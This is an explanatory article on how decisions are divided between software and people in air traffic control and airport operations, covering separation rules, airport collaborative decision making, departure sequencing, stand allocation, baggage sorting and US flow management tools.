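# Automation in Air Traffic Control and Airport Operations: What Machines Decide and Where Their Authority Ends

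## Who decides what as a flight moves from gate to gate?

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding, both in the air and on runways and taxiways, while keeping traffic moving. Controllers follow aircraft on radar or by sight from a tower and instruct pilots by radio or data link. Airlines, airport companies and ground crews make their own decisions about the same flights. Computers have been used in this work since the 1960s, and today software forecasts congestion, computes departure sequences, suggests routes and warns of aircraft on converging paths.

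*Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a person used to do. This definition covers everything from a display that labels each radar dot with a callsign to a system that would instruct pilots by itself, but it doesn't specify who makes the final decision. Here, "decision authority" means the power to make that final decision about what an aircraft, vehicle or flight schedule will do. A program that only informs or advises has no decision authority, however good its advice.

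The FAA, which regulates aviation in the United States and runs the country's air traffic control, handles more than 45,000 flights and 2.9 million airline passengers on an average day. For 2025 the FAA (2026) counted more than 17 million flights, with a peak of 56,676 on 17 July. Isenstadt (2026), in *Scoop*, reported an FAA forecast of 417,775 flights for the nine days around Thanksgiving 2026, or about 46,400 a day.

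Europe averaged 30,474 flights a day in 2025, according to ATC Network's *2025 European aviation in numbers*, and summer traffic is well above that. Euronews' *Europe saw record number of summer flights despite Middle East war* (2026) gives a headline figure of 35,959 a day. As of late August, the busiest day on record was 24 July 2026, with 37,659 flights, according to a count by the intergovernmental body EUROCONTROL reported in aero.de's *Im Flugsommer 2026 folgt Tagesrekord auf Tagesrekord* (2026).

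### Before the aircraft moves

For a scheduled flight of about two hours between two large airports, the airline sets the timetable months ahead. At busy European airports, the timetable must fit the take-off and landing slots that an independent coordinator has allocated. On the day of the flight, the airline's operations centre makes the first decisions. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes the centre at Alaska Airlines, which runs roughly 1,500 flights on a typical day. Dispatchers guide most of them from one floor of an office building near Seattle-Tacoma airport, each using up to five screens of traffic, weather and wind.

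A dispatcher plans the route and the fuel. Since 2021 Alaska's dispatchers have used Flyways AI, a program from the startup Air Space Intelligence that takes in the same data they do, predicts how conditions will develop and suggests more efficient routes, but the dispatcher still chooses the route. Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations control, told Rose that the dispatchers needed some convincing that Flyways was "a decision-making aid" and would not "run rogue". Alaska credits the program with saving tens of thousands of flying hours and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. Those figures seem inconsistent, and at least one probably needs qualification, because a Boeing 737 burns about 800 gallons an hour and 10,000 hours would therefore use about 8 million gallons.

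In the United States the captain and the dispatcher share legal responsibility for the flight plan, and the flight cannot leave unless both agree to it. The plan then goes to flow managers, who match the number of flights to what airports and airspace can handle. In most of Europe, EUROCONTROL's Network Manager does this with a flow management position in each control centre. The FAA has a national command centre in Virginia and traffic managers at its larger facilities. Since September 2026 it has also used SMART, an AI planning tool from the company behind Flyways.

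When too many flights are due to enter the same airspace in the same hour, European flow managers routinely hold some of them on the ground by giving each a calculated take-off time. In the week of 6 to 12 July 2026, EUROCONTROL (2026) counted 6,617 flights a day delayed this way, 18% of the total. The delay averaged 2.66 minutes across all flights, or about 15 minutes for each flight held. Three weeks later, in worse weather, the share of flights held was 22% (EUROCONTROL, 2026).

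The airport operator usually decides which stand an aircraft uses, though at many American airports the airline leases its gates and assigns them itself. While the aircraft is parked, the ground handler, often a contractor, unloads and loads it, then pushes it back for departure. Handlers have little formal authority over the flight, but in practice they can prevent it from leaving, because an aircraft cannot depart with an open hold door, regardless of where a computer has placed it in the departure sequence.

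### Clearance and separation

Once the doors are shut, the crew calls for permission to move. In the United States, the crew often arranges pushback with a ramp controller who works for the airline or the airport, because the FAA's definition of air traffic excludes loading ramps and parking areas. Controllers in the tower decide how aircraft move on the taxiways and runways.

Air traffic controllers direct a flight by issuing clearances. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, defines a clearance as an authorisation for an aircraft to proceed under conditions that an air traffic control unit specifies. *ATC Clearance*, an entry in the online safety reference SKYbrary, adds that controllers issue clearances only to separate traffic and speed it along. A flight receives a series of clearances to taxi, take off, climb, follow a route, approach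 and land.

Under the FAA's *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* (2023), part of the agency's manual for pilots, a clearance protects an aircraft only from other aircraft the controller knows about, and it does not entitle a pilot to break a rule or fly unsafely. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft, and the final authority on it. A pilot who cannot safely do what the controller asks therefore says so and gets a different clearance. Once a pilot accepts a clearance, they must follow it except in an emergency or when the onboard collision avoidance system orders a climb or descent.

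Either the controller or the pilot can stop a clearance. The controller sees the other traffic, while the pilot knows the state of the aircraft, the fuel and the weather ahead.

After take-off the tower hands the flight to approach control, which handles both arrivals and departures within some tens of miles of the airport. Approach control then hands it to an en route centre, which divides its airspace into sectors and puts a controller or a small team in charge of each. Europe's network plan covers 68 such centres. At every boundary one controller hands the flight to the next, who becomes responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft.

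Separation means keeping aircraft at least a set distance or time apart. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the rulebook for American controllers, typically requires at least 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) between aircraft on radar in approach airspace and 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) en route. CANSO's *Vacations Can Be Read in the Sky* (2026), an article on Swiss traffic from the trade body for air navigation providers, also gives 5 nautical miles as the standard for aircraft in flight. Vertical distance can replace horizontal distance, so one airliner may cross directly over another if they are far enough apart in height. Flying's *Separation Standards* gives the usual vertical minimum as 1,000 feet.

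The minimum separation between aircraft depends partly on how precisely radar can locate them, and precision falls with distance. With a single approach radar, controllers can keep aircraft 3 miles apart only within 40 miles of the antenna, and must keep them 5 miles apart beyond that. Wake turbulence, the rough air behind a large aircraft, can increase the minimum, so a small aircraft landing behind a heavy one may need 6 miles. On the last 10 miles before the runway, the minimum can drop to 2.5 miles if, among other conditions, landing aircraft clear the runway in an average of 50 seconds or less.

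The FAA also requires a controller who has not coordinated with the neighbouring controller to keep aircraft at least half the separation minimum from their shared boundary (1.5 miles where the minimum is 3, and 2.5 where it is 5). If both controllers do this, their aircraft stay legally separated. A departing flight may leave approach airspace 3 miles from another aircraft and widen the gap to 5 miles afterwards, but only if the two facilities have a written agreement and the flights meet conditions such as diverging courses or a faster aircraft in front.

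The order reverses on the way down. The en route centre hands the flight to approach control, which merges several streams of arrivals into one queue for the runway. The tower clears the flight to land and directs it along the taxiways, and the airport operator or the airline provides the stand. If the stand is still occupied, the aircraft has to wait, sometimes on a taxiway that other aircraft need.

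### How much time there is, and what a mistake costs

These decisions differ most in how long people have to make them and in what happens when they get them wrong.

Resources and flows are planned hours to months ahead. Airlines set timetables, airports allot stands, control centres roster staff, and the Network Manager looks for where demand will exceed capacity. Avi-Go's *EUROCONTROL Forecasts European Air Traffic Above 37,000 Flights on Fridays in September* (2026) reported that the edition of the Network Manager's seasonal plan that took effect on 28 August 2026 looked eight weeks ahead. A planning mistake normally causes delay and costs money. By mid-July 2026, French centres had produced 29% of Europe's en route delay for the year, which EUROCONTROL attributed mainly to capacity, staff shortages and trouble with the move to a new system. Control room staff could not have fixed those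 problems on the day.

Sequencing means deciding which aircraft goes first at the runway or at a point where routes merge. The time available for this ranges from minutes to an hour. A bad order wastes runway time and fuel. Suppose a small aircraft has to stay 6 miles behind a heavy one, where another arrival would have needed only 3. At an approach speed of 140 knots, the extra 3 miles add about 77 seconds between landings, and at a busy airport this delays every aircraft behind. Controllers can usually still fix a poor sequence by slowing an aircraft down or giving it a longer route.

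Separation and collision avoidance allow minutes for a decision at best, and only seconds at the end. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 miles a minute and would cover the 5 miles between them in about 19 seconds. Controllers therefore act on a conflict, a predicted loss of separation, well before the aircraft reach the minimum. A breach of the minimum seldom leads to a collision, because the margin exists to absorb errors. But once the margin is gone, there may be no time to correct a second mistake, and a collision could kill everyone on board both aircraft.

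A planning error can become a safety problem. If planners send too many flights into a sector, the controller there has more conflicts to solve. Controllers and their managers respond by refusing traffic. The FAA also slows flights to maintain safety when equipment fails, and its *Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) Fact Sheet* (2025) reports that delay minutes from equipment trouble in 2025 ran about 300 percent above the average for 2010 to 2024. Air traffic control can trade delay for safety in this way only while the people nearest the aircraft have the power to refuse traffic. That power keeps the consequences tolerable even when a program that plans flows is wrong fairly often, and the program's errors would do much more harm without it.

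### Which part of the job the machine does

"The computer does it" can mean several things even for a single task. The usual way to take a task apart comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four stages, each of which can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic. Applied to two of the tasks above, they look like this:

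| Stage | Choosing a route at the airline | Keeping two aircraft apart |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting wind, weather and traffic data | Tracking both aircraft and displaying position and height |
| Analysing it | Forecasting time, fuel and congestion on each route | Computing whether the two will come too close |
| Selecting a decision | Choosing one route | Choosing which aircraft turns, climbs or descends |
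| Carrying it out | Filing the flight plan | Giving the clearance to the pilot |

Flyways does nearly all of the first two stages and part of the third, since it narrows the options to a few suggestions. The stages can be automated separately in practice. Perry, Segall and Kaber, in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, studied controllers' awareness of the traffic using a simulation that could automate any one of the four stages and leave the rest to the person, with a fully manual mode for comparison.

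The scheme has a weakness in describing authority, because automation at an early stage can determine the outcome of a later one. If a display filters out an aircraft, the controller never sees it and makes no decision about it. A dispatcher who has a single suggestion and thirty other flights to plan will usually accept the suggestion. Parasuraman and colleagues made a related point when they wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

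To understand a tool, one therefore needs to know not only its stage but also who may refuse its output, how long they have to do so, and what happens if nobody acts. An older scale of ten levels, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978, shows why the last point matters. At its fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the sixth, it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the person doesn't respond, the computer therefore acts at the sixth level but not at the fifth, even if the suggestion is identical and the same person has the power to refuse it.

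A dispatcher may refuse a route suggested by Flyways and usually has minutes or more to decide. If the dispatcher ignores the suggestion, the existing plan stands. A pilot may also refuse a controller's clearance to descend, but has only a few seconds before the controller expects a reply. If nobody says anything, the aircraft carries on as last cleared, at perhaps eight miles a minute, towards whatever the controller wanted it to avoid. Leaving things as they are is safe for an aircraft on its stand, but in the air it is safe only while the last clearance keeps the aircraft clear of others. A tool that stops producing output when it fails can therefore do harm in the air without issuing a wrong instruction.

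## How does an airport keep thousands of changing facts in step?

Before an aircraft can leave its stand, it needs fuel, bags, a crew, passengers and usually a tug. Several companies supply these, and each keeps its own records. If the airline expects the flight to be ready at 10:20 but the tower still has 10:00, the tower will hold a place in the departure queue that nobody can use. A tug may also stand idle while another flight needs it, even though everyone acted sensibly on the times they had.

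The first tool is an airport operational database, a central record of every flight due in or out. It typically holds the aircraft's type and registration, its stand, gate and baggage belt, and the scheduled, estimated and actual time of each event. Passenger screens, stand planning, baggage sorting and billing all use it, so one change can affect many of them. If an airline swaps a small aircraft for a larger one, the new aircraft may not fit its stand and may need more time on the ground than planned.

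A database is only as current as the entries people make in it. According to Cappellazzo's *What is A-CDM*, airports without a better arrangement often work from published schedules, which airlines draw up months ahead, or from flight plans filed about three hours before departure. Airlines often fail to update either. Pickup and Huet point out in *Airport* that airlines must amend a flight plan only when the delay reaches 15 minutes, so a flight running 14 minutes late can appear on time to everyone else.

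In Europe, the shared procedure for this is airport collaborative decision making (A-CDM), under which the airport, airlines, handlers and air traffic control update and use one set of times. The fullest public account is EUROCONTROL's manual *Airport CDM Implementation* (2012), which describes A-CDM as voluntary cooperation that the partners at each airport set down in a memorandum of understanding. The ATM Master Plan lists a later edition, issued in March 2017, among its reference documents. *Updated list of A-CDM, Advanced ATC TWR and ANI airports* (Gradinaru, 2025) lists 34 airports using the full procedure in September 2025, counting the Melsbroek air base beside Brussels Airport.

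The two most important times are the target off-block time (TOBT) and the target start-up approval time (TSAT). The airline or its handler sets the TOBT, which is when they expect the doors to be closed, the boarding bridge removed, the tug in place and the aircraft able to move at once. Air traffic control sets the TSAT, which is when the crew can expect permission to start engines and push back. The TSAT is never earlier than the TOBT.

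EUROCONTROL sets quite strict limits on who can change these times. Airlines and handlers can edit only their own flights, and they can't move a TSAT directly. Only air traffic control can change the runway in use, the departure capacity or the sequence. It can't edit the airline's details, so a controller who doubts a TOBT can't correct it.

### Sixteen milestones and fourteen alarms

The A-CDM platform, the software that links the partners' systems, tracks each flight through sixteen events. After each event, the software recalculates the times that depend on it and compares them with the flight plan. The table follows EUROCONTROL's manual, though airports set many of the tolerances themselves.

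| | Milestone | Source of the time | Result of a missed or inconsistent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight plan activated, normally 3 hours before planned departure from the stand | Airline | Alert if the plan and the airport slot disagree; A-CDM processing may stop |
| 2 | Two hours before planned departure | Clock; the Network Manager issues any calculated take-off time | Alert if the incoming aircraft can't be ready within 15 minutes of the plan |
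| 3 | Take-off from the previous airport | Previous airport | Same check; possible alert if the aircraft is not airborne |
| 4 | Entry into local airspace | Air traffic control | Alert if the TOBT is over 15 minutes from the flight plan |
| 5 | Final approach | Air traffic control | Same |
| 6 | Landing | Air traffic control or aircraft data link | Same |
| 7 | Arrival on stand | Data link, docking system, ground surveillance or manual entry | Same |
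| 8 | Ground handling starts | Airline or handler | Same |
| 9 | Final confirmation of the TOBT | Airline or handler | Same |
| 10 | TSAT issued | Air traffic control | Alert after too many further TOBT changes, for example three |
| 11 | Boarding starts | Airport system, airline or handler | Alert if boarding has not begun by, for example, 30 minutes before the TOBT |
| 12 | Aircraft ready | Airline or handler | Alert about 3 minutes after the TOBT |
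| 13 | Start-up requested | Pilot, through air traffic control | Alert about 2 minutes after the TSAT; the airline should send a new TOBT |
| 14 | Start-up approved | Air traffic control | Alert to air traffic control; flight gets a new place |
| 15 | Departure from the stand | Data link, docking system, ground surveillance or manual entry | No alert; the Network Manager freezes any calculated take-off time |
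| 16 | Take-off | Air traffic control or data link | No alert; flight leaves the sequence |

EUROCONTROL highly recommends ten of the sixteen milestones and recommends the other six, so local practice varies. Swedavia's *A-CDM Manual Stockholm Arlanda*, for example, marks milestones 8, 12 and 13 as not used.

Early in the process, the software can calculate a TOBT automatically. Suppose flight B's incoming aircraft should land at 09:10. With 6 minutes to taxi in and a minimum turnaround of 45 minutes, it can leave the stand at 10:01. If the flight plan gives 09:55, the 6-minute difference triggers no alert. If the landing slips to 09:20, the calculated TOBT becomes 10:11, which is 16 minutes after the plan, and the airline gets an alert. The handler may know that the cabin can go uncleaned this time and enter 10:03, which replaces the calculated TOBT.

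EUROCONTROL's manual standardises fourteen alerts, numbered CDM01 to CDM14, so that an airline receives the same wording at every airport. Nearly all go to the airline or handler. Only CDM12, for a flight that has not started or pushed back at its target start-up approval time (TSAT), is addressed to air traffic control.

Most alerts do not change a flight's place in the departure sequence. If the TOBT and the flight plan do not match, for example, the flight keeps its place, but controllers may withhold start-up until the airline corrects the plan. But a flight that misses its TSAT needs a new TOBT, and the sequence has to be rebuilt around it. If someone deletes the TOBT, the flight drops out of the sequence.

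Who is responsible for a delay can also depend on where the work happens. When crews de-ice an aircraft on its stand, the time counts towards the TOBT, which the airline or handler must estimate. At a remote de-icing pad, it counts as taxi time. In EUROCONTROL's illustrations, the aircraft takes off at 10:15 either way, but it leaves the stand at 10:01 if it is de-iced there and at 09:50 if it is de-iced at a remote pad.

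### How the departure sequencer works

If controllers let aircraft push back in the order crews call, the aircraft queue at the runway with their engines running. A pre-departure sequencer has them wait at the stand instead. It adds the expected taxi time to each flight's target off-block time (TOBT) to find the earliest possible take-off, assigns a runway time, and subtracts the taxi time from that to get the target start-up approval time (TSAT).

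Suppose three flights want the same runway, which can take one departure every 4 minutes from 10:10. Sorted by earliest possible take-off, they come out like this:

| Flight | TOBT | Taxi time | Earliest take-off | Assigned take-off | TSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10:01 | 8 min | 10:09 | 10:10 | 10:02 |
| A | 10:00 | 12 min | 10:12 | 10:14 | 10:02 |
| C | 10:02 | 15 min | 10:17 | 10:18 | 10:03 |

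B takes off first, although A is ready first, because A can't reach the runway before 10:12. If the sequencer had put A first, the 10:10 departure time would have gone unused and all three flights would have finished 4 minutes later. The aircraft wait a combined 4 minutes on their stands instead of at the runway. A and B have the same TSAT, which could be a problem if they are on adjacent stands and can't push back together. In that case, A could leave at 10:01 and wait one minute at the runway.

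Now B's TOBT slips to 10:11. Its earliest take-off becomes 10:19, so it misses 10:18 by a minute:

| Flight | TOBT | Taxi time | Earliest take-off | Assigned take-off | TSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00 | 12 min | 10:12 | 10:14 | 10:02 |
| C | 10:02 | 15 min | 10:17 | 10:18 | 10:03 |
| B | 10:11 | 8 min | 10:19 | 10:22 | 10:14 |

A ten-minute slip delays B by twelve minutes at the runway. Neither A nor C can get there by 10:10, so that departure slot goes unused.

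Real sequencers account for more factors. The gap between departures varies with wake turbulence and the aircraft's routes, arrivals may share the runway, and some flights have a calculated take-off time to meet. Planners may also want a short queue at the runway so that a late aircraft doesn't leave the runway idle. Airlines can ask for one of their flights to go before another, and EUROCONTROL has air traffic control grant these requests when it can do so without harming other traffic.

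The controller can override all of it. A TSAT predicts when the crew will get permission to start up, but the crew still needs that permission from a controller, who may give it before the TSAT or withhold it after. If nobody acts, the aircraft stays parked. That makes the sequencer fairly safe to automate, although it would be of little use if controllers had to question every TSAT it produced.

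### Forecasting taxi and turnaround times

The example assumed that the taxi times were known, but many airports have used a single default taxi time for each runway, regardless of the stand. If the sequencer had used 12 minutes for all three original flights, it would have calculated that none could use the runway at 10:10 and assigned A to 10:14, B to 10:18 and C to 10:22. B would have reached the runway 4 minutes early and queued with its engines on. C would have arrived at 10:25, 3 minutes after its assigned time.

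EUROCONTROL set tentative accuracy targets for taxi-time forecasts. They should be within 7 minutes when the flight is two to three hours from leaving its stand, within 5 minutes from two hours to half an hour before it leaves, and within 2 minutes after that. As a first improvement, EUROCONTROL's manual proposes using historical averages for each stand and runway, with extra time for the queue. Predictions based on live ground surveillance would come later. Controllers can correct the forecasts by hand.

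Machine-learned forecasts extend this approach. A developer trains a model on past flights, using inputs such as stand, runway, aircraft type, weather and the number of aircraft already taxiing. Training finds the combination of these inputs that best reproduces the recorded times. Turnaround models work the same way, using the arrival time, airline, aircraft type and progress of the work on the stand.

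An average error can make such a model seem more reliable than controllers will find it. If the errors follow a normal distribution and average 2 minutes in size, about one forecast in 22 will still be wrong by more than 5 minutes. At an airport with 600 departures a day, that is about 27 flights. Turnaround errors are probably worse, because an aircraft can easily be ready an hour late but is hardly ever ready an hour early.

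Take-off time depends on both forecasts, but the one with the larger error matters more, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With a typical error of 4 minutes for readiness and 2 for taxiing, the combined error is about 4.5 minutes. Halving the taxi error reduces this only to 4.1 minutes, while cutting the readiness error to 3 minutes reduces it to 3.6. Pickup and Huet similarly concluded from airport experience that take-off times barely become more predictable unless off-block times do. Booth's training slides, *Airport*, follow a Heathrow flight that left its stand at 20:12 with a taxi forecast of 18 minutes and took off at 20:30, exactly on its calculated time. The system aims for such a match, but one teaching example can't show how often it happens.

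Camera-based systems are meant to reduce the larger error. Cameras overlook the stand, and image-recognition software records events such as the bridge connecting, the fuel truck arriving and the hold doors closing. A second model uses the events so far to estimate the time remaining. If fuelling normally ends 15 minutes before departure and hasn't begun with 20 minutes left, the model can forecast a delay before anyone on the ramp enters an update. The cameras can't detect a missing passenger, a crew member delayed on another flight or a warning light in the cockpit. An operator buying such a system should ask how large its errors are on disrupted flights, and how they compare with the errors in the handler's own TOBT at the same moment.

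An airport can set such a forecast to prompt the handler to check the TOBT, which leaves the decision with the handler, or to rewrite the TOBT automatically. An automatic change can make a flight lose its place in the queue, so handlers will want a quick way to reverse it. In EUROCONTROL's procedure, a manual TOBT takes precedence over a calculated estimate, which keeps the decision with the people at the aircraft.

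### Why handlers enter the wrong time

Some TOBT errors are unintentional. The person loading bags may have no free hand and no computer terminal, and the person entering the TOBT may be in an office and responsible for several flights at once. But even a handler who knows exactly when a flight will be ready can have a reason not to report it.

A fourth flight, D, now joins the original three. It is ready at 10:01 and needs 9 minutes to taxi. The take-off times are then B 10:10, D 10:14, A 10:18 and C 10:22. At 09:50 B's handler realises that the aircraft will probably not be ready until 10:11. If the handler enters this at once, the other three each move up 4 minutes and B takes off at 10:22. If the handler says nothing until B misses its TSAT, the 10:10 take-off time goes unused, the others keep their times and B takes off at 10:26. All four flights then leave 4 minutes later than they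 would have if the handler had entered the delay at once.

The work might also catch up, in which case B keeps 10:10. Counting only B's own take-off time, the handler does better to say nothing whenever the chance of catching up is above one in four. Reporting a later TOBT can also cause trouble for the handler, because it puts the delay on record while the airline still has time to ask whose fault it is.

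Handlers may also be tempted to do the opposite and pad the TOBT. A handler who always enters a time ten minutes later than necessary will rarely miss it, but the aircraft may then sit ready on a stand that another flight needs. Its TSAT can't be earlier than the padded TOBT unless someone corrects the TOBT.

The alerts at milestones 11 and 12 catch some optimistic TOBTs, though the second comes only after the TOBT has passed. A limit on changes after the TSAT is issued discourages handlers from revising the TOBT every few minutes. It may also discourage honest updates, because a handler who has used two of three changes will want to save the last. EUROCONTROL's manual shows a large display in front of an aircraft, where both ground staff and pilots can see the TOBT. Munich Airport made a training film about updating the TOBT correctly and on time. EUROCONTROL also recommends analysing afterwards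 why individual flights missed their milestones.

Training helps with ignorance and forgetfulness, but it doesn't remove the incentive to report delays late. To do that, an airport would have to make an early, honest update more rewarding than a late one, perhaps by giving a flight that reports a delay in good time some protection in the new sequence. Automatic forecasts would also help, because a handler gains less by keeping quiet if the camera has already detected that the fuel truck is missing.

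### Allocating stands

A late TOBT also affects the next aircraft due on the stand. Stand allocation is a standard optimisation problem. For each flight *f* and stand *s*, let the variable x(f,s) be 1 if the flight gets that stand and 0 if it doesn't. An airport with 300 flights and 80 stands has 24,000 such variables.

The constraints rule out impossible plans. Each flight must get exactly one stand, so its x(f,s) values add up to 1. If flights *f* and *g* are on the ground at the same time, x(f,s) + x(g,s) can't exceed 1 for any stand *s*. x(f,s) is fixed at 0 if the aircraft is too large for the stand or the gate lacks the border controls its passengers need. Further constraints stop two wide aircraft from using neighbouring stands that have room for only one.

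The objective is usually to minimise the total penalty, the sum of c(f,s) × x(f,s), where c(f,s) covers drawbacks such as bussing passengers to a remote stand, towing, or ignoring an airline's preference. Walking distance for connecting passengers is harder to include because it depends on where both flights park. Including it requires multiplying pairs of variables, which makes the problem much slower to solve exactly.

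Planners exercise most of their judgement in setting the penalties. Suppose one aircraft leaves a stand at 10:10, another arrives at 10:20, and the planners want a 15-minute gap between them. If the gap is a strict rule, the second aircraft goes to a remote stand. If each missing minute instead adds 4 penalty points and a remote stand adds 50, the 5-minute shortfall adds only 20, so the program puts both aircraft on the same stand. When the first flight's TOBT then slips to 10:25, the second has to wait on the taxiway. The program applied the penalties correctly, but the planners may have set the one for a short gap too low.

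The airport's stand planner can override the result, and so can an airline at gates it controls. Controllers don't choose the stand, but they can stop an aircraft from taxiing to it. If nobody intervenes, the last allocation remains in force, even when the stand is still occupied. EUROCONTROL prefers no stand or gate changes in the last 30 minutes before landing, when ground crews and passengers may already be moving. An optimiser that keeps changing the plan for slight improvements can therefore do more harm than good.

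### Sorting baggage without asking anyone

In an automated baggage hall, software has full authority to decide where each bag goes. The tag printed at check-in carries a ten-digit number, and the airline sends the airport a message linking that number to a flight. Scanners over the conveyor read the tag, the control software looks up the flight and its loading point, and a mechanical diverter sends the bag down the right branch. On a conveyor moving at 2 metres a second, with the scanner 10 metres before the junction, the system has 5 seconds to route the bag, which is too little time for a person to approve each one.

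People can still change the system's instructions and handle exceptions. Supervisors choose which loading point serves which flight, close a branch or stop the belt. Staff identify bags with unreadable tags, and a security officer can remove a bag or examine an image the screening machine has flagged. Before loading, a handler scans the tag again, and the system can reject the bag, for example if the passenger has not boarded.

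Full automation is tolerable in baggage sorting because errors usually do little harm and someone can often catch them before departure. A bag with no valid destination can go round again or to a manual sorting area, and a bag put on the wrong flight normally means an upset passenger and a courier delivery. The more serious errors come from shared data. If the database lists the wrong loading point for a flight, the sorting machine will misdirect every bag for that flight at full speed without reporting a fault.

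### When the plan no longer fits

Someone has to give the sequencer the number of departures the runway can take. In snow, or with a disabled aircraft on the runway, that number is a guess. EUROCONTROL recommends that a coordinator call together a "CDM cell" of representatives from every partner, each with the power to make decisions. The cell finds the tightest bottleneck, declares the airport's capacity, and decides such things as which areas to clear of snow first and which flights to delay or cancel.

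An airport operations centre makes this arrangement permanent. Staff from the airport, airlines, handlers and air traffic control sit together, or meet online, and watch the terminal as well as the airfield. Their main product is the airport operations plan, a forecast of demand, capacity and resources that they revise as the day approaches. If the plan shows a security queue that will hold up 200 passengers at 17:00, the centre can open more lanes at 16:00, before the queue causes a run of late TOBTs.

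The most closely connected European airports, called "advanced network integrated", share part of this plan with the Network Manager and exchange information earlier than the usual three hours before departure. They account for 15 of the 34 entries in Gradinaru's list. Software has less authority than usual on the worst days. Forecasting tools may suggest a lower capacity or a list of flights to delay, but the centre's members decide, each within their own powers. An airport manager, for example, can close a taxiway but has no right to cancel an airline's flight.

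### What A-CDM has achieved

The most detailed evaluation, by Pickup and Huet, is now about a decade old and drew mainly on data from the first 17 airports to adopt the full procedure. To see whether taxi-out times had fallen, they used a seasonal Mann-Kendall test, which checks whether later values in a series are lower than earlier ones more often than chance would explain. Average reductions ranged from 0.25 to 3 minutes per departure, but four airports showed no significant reduction.

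The test can detect a lasting fall but can't establish its cause, since a new taxiway or a change in airline schedules could also produce one. The comparison had no matched group of airports without A-CDM, and one of the two researchers worked at EUROCONTROL, which promotes the procedure. Four airports showed no clear gain, which is some reassurance that the analysis didn't simply confirm what its sponsor hoped for. Their results also suggest that A-CDM saves little taxi time where aircraft seldom queue.

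Pickup and Huet studied how Heathrow recovered from disruption, using two years of data from before A-CDM and two from after. They looked for periods of at least an hour in which departures were 3 minutes or more apart, then timed the first 60 take-offs after normal spacing returned. These took 20 minutes less on average with A-CDM. This is perhaps the most persuasive of the local results, because knowing which aircraft are ready should help most during recovery from disruption.

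Better take-off forecasts also help flow managers. When a flow restriction included no flights from A-CDM airports, a flight had a 22% chance of being delayed by at least 40 minutes. When 40% of the flights came from A-CDM airports, the chance was 4% for those flights and 7% for the rest. That difference is too large to credit to A-CDM alone, and the restrictions with many A-CDM flights may also have been milder or in different places. In simulations, connecting Europe's 50 busiest airports allowed 3.5% to 5.5% more en route capacity without increasing the risk of overloading a sector.

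International Airport Review's *Foreword* reported that the 2016 EUROCONTROL assessment expected airports to recover the investment in 18 months, counting only the airlines' savings. That estimate combines costs and savings across partners. The airport may pay for the platform and the handler for the extra work, while the airline saves on fuel, so the savings don't improve the handler's incentives.

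The formal standards have changed more slowly than the software. EUROCAE's *Minimum Technical Specifications for Airport CDM Systems* (2025) replaced a version from 2008.

### The American counterpart

In the United States, the FAA is installing the Terminal Flight Data Manager, which is built around the control tower rather than a partnership across the airport. Its most visible part is the electronic flight strip. Tower controllers have traditionally kept a paper strip for each flight, written clearances on it and handed it to the next controller. Electronic strips appear on a screen and update in real time.

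FedScoop (2026) described the display at the vendor, Leidos, as deliberately plain. Almost everything is grey so that red items stand out, and controllers can drag the strips where they want them. The strips provide and record information, but the controller still decides what the aircraft does.

The fuller version of the system also schedules traffic on the ground, using surface metering to hold departures back so the taxiways don't clog. As of September 2025, FAA's *TFDM Implementation Map and Timeline* assigned this version to 27 large airports, and electronic strips with more limited scheduling to another 22. Airlines or airports often run the ramps, so metering has to work through them, and a ramp controller can undo it by ignoring a suggested time. Tower controllers can also deviate from the schedule.

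The expected savings per flight are modest. *Terminal Flight Data Manager (TFDM) Environmental Benefits Assessment* (Reynolds, 2016) forecast that the system would save about 300 million gallons of fuel at 27 airports between 2016 and 2048. Spread evenly, this is around 920 gallons per airport per day. If a taxiing narrow-body burns about 4 gallons a minute, that equals some 230 minutes of taxiing a day, or 23 seconds per flight at an airport with 600 daily departures. This would be near the bottom of the range that Pickup and Huet found in Europe, and the forecast was made before any tower had the system.

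Deployment of electronic flight strips began in 2022 and has sped up recently. According to the FAA, Reagan National Airport near Washington was one of 15 airports with the strips when it received them in February 2026. The FAA's *Paper to Digital* (2026) announced that Fort Lauderdale became the 19th tower to have them in late July. Dayton and Louisville followed in August. Louisville was the 21st, according to the FAA's *Electronic Flight Strips Roll Out in Louisville* (2026).

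Under its wider modernisation plan, the FAA now aims to bring the system's tools to 89 airports by the end of 2028. If the 89 include the towers already equipped, the agency had 68 left at the end of August 2026 and 28 months to do them, or about 2.4 a month. It had averaged roughly one a month since February, though it equipped three in the last five weeks. Strips are also easier to introduce than metering, which needs airlines to report when their aircraft will really be ready. American airlines have the same reasons as European handlers to report optimistic times.

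## Which flow decisions does software make, and who can refuse them?

Flow management holds an aircraft on its stand because of a bottleneck elsewhere, such as fog at the destination or a shortage of controllers along the route, whereas surface metering holds it there because the departure airport is busy. An aircraft waiting on the ground burns little or no fuel, and controllers don't have to keep it apart from other traffic as they would if it were circling. But someone has to choose which flights wait, and each airline would prefer to see its competitors' flights delayed rather than its own.

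In the United States and Europe, software makes that choice flight by flight, using rules people set in advance. SMART, the AI tool the FAA introduced in September 2026, has much less authority than these older programs but has caused a bigger political dispute.

### Ground delay programmes in the United States

When more flights are due at an airport than can land there, the FAA can start a ground delay programme. Traffic managers at its Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, set the programme's hours, the number of landings per hour and the departure airports it will cover. Software then divides the period into landing slots, gives one to each flight and subtracts the flying time to get a take-off time. If a flight takes 90 minutes and has a landing slot at 10:12, it should take off at 08:42, give or take 5 minutes.

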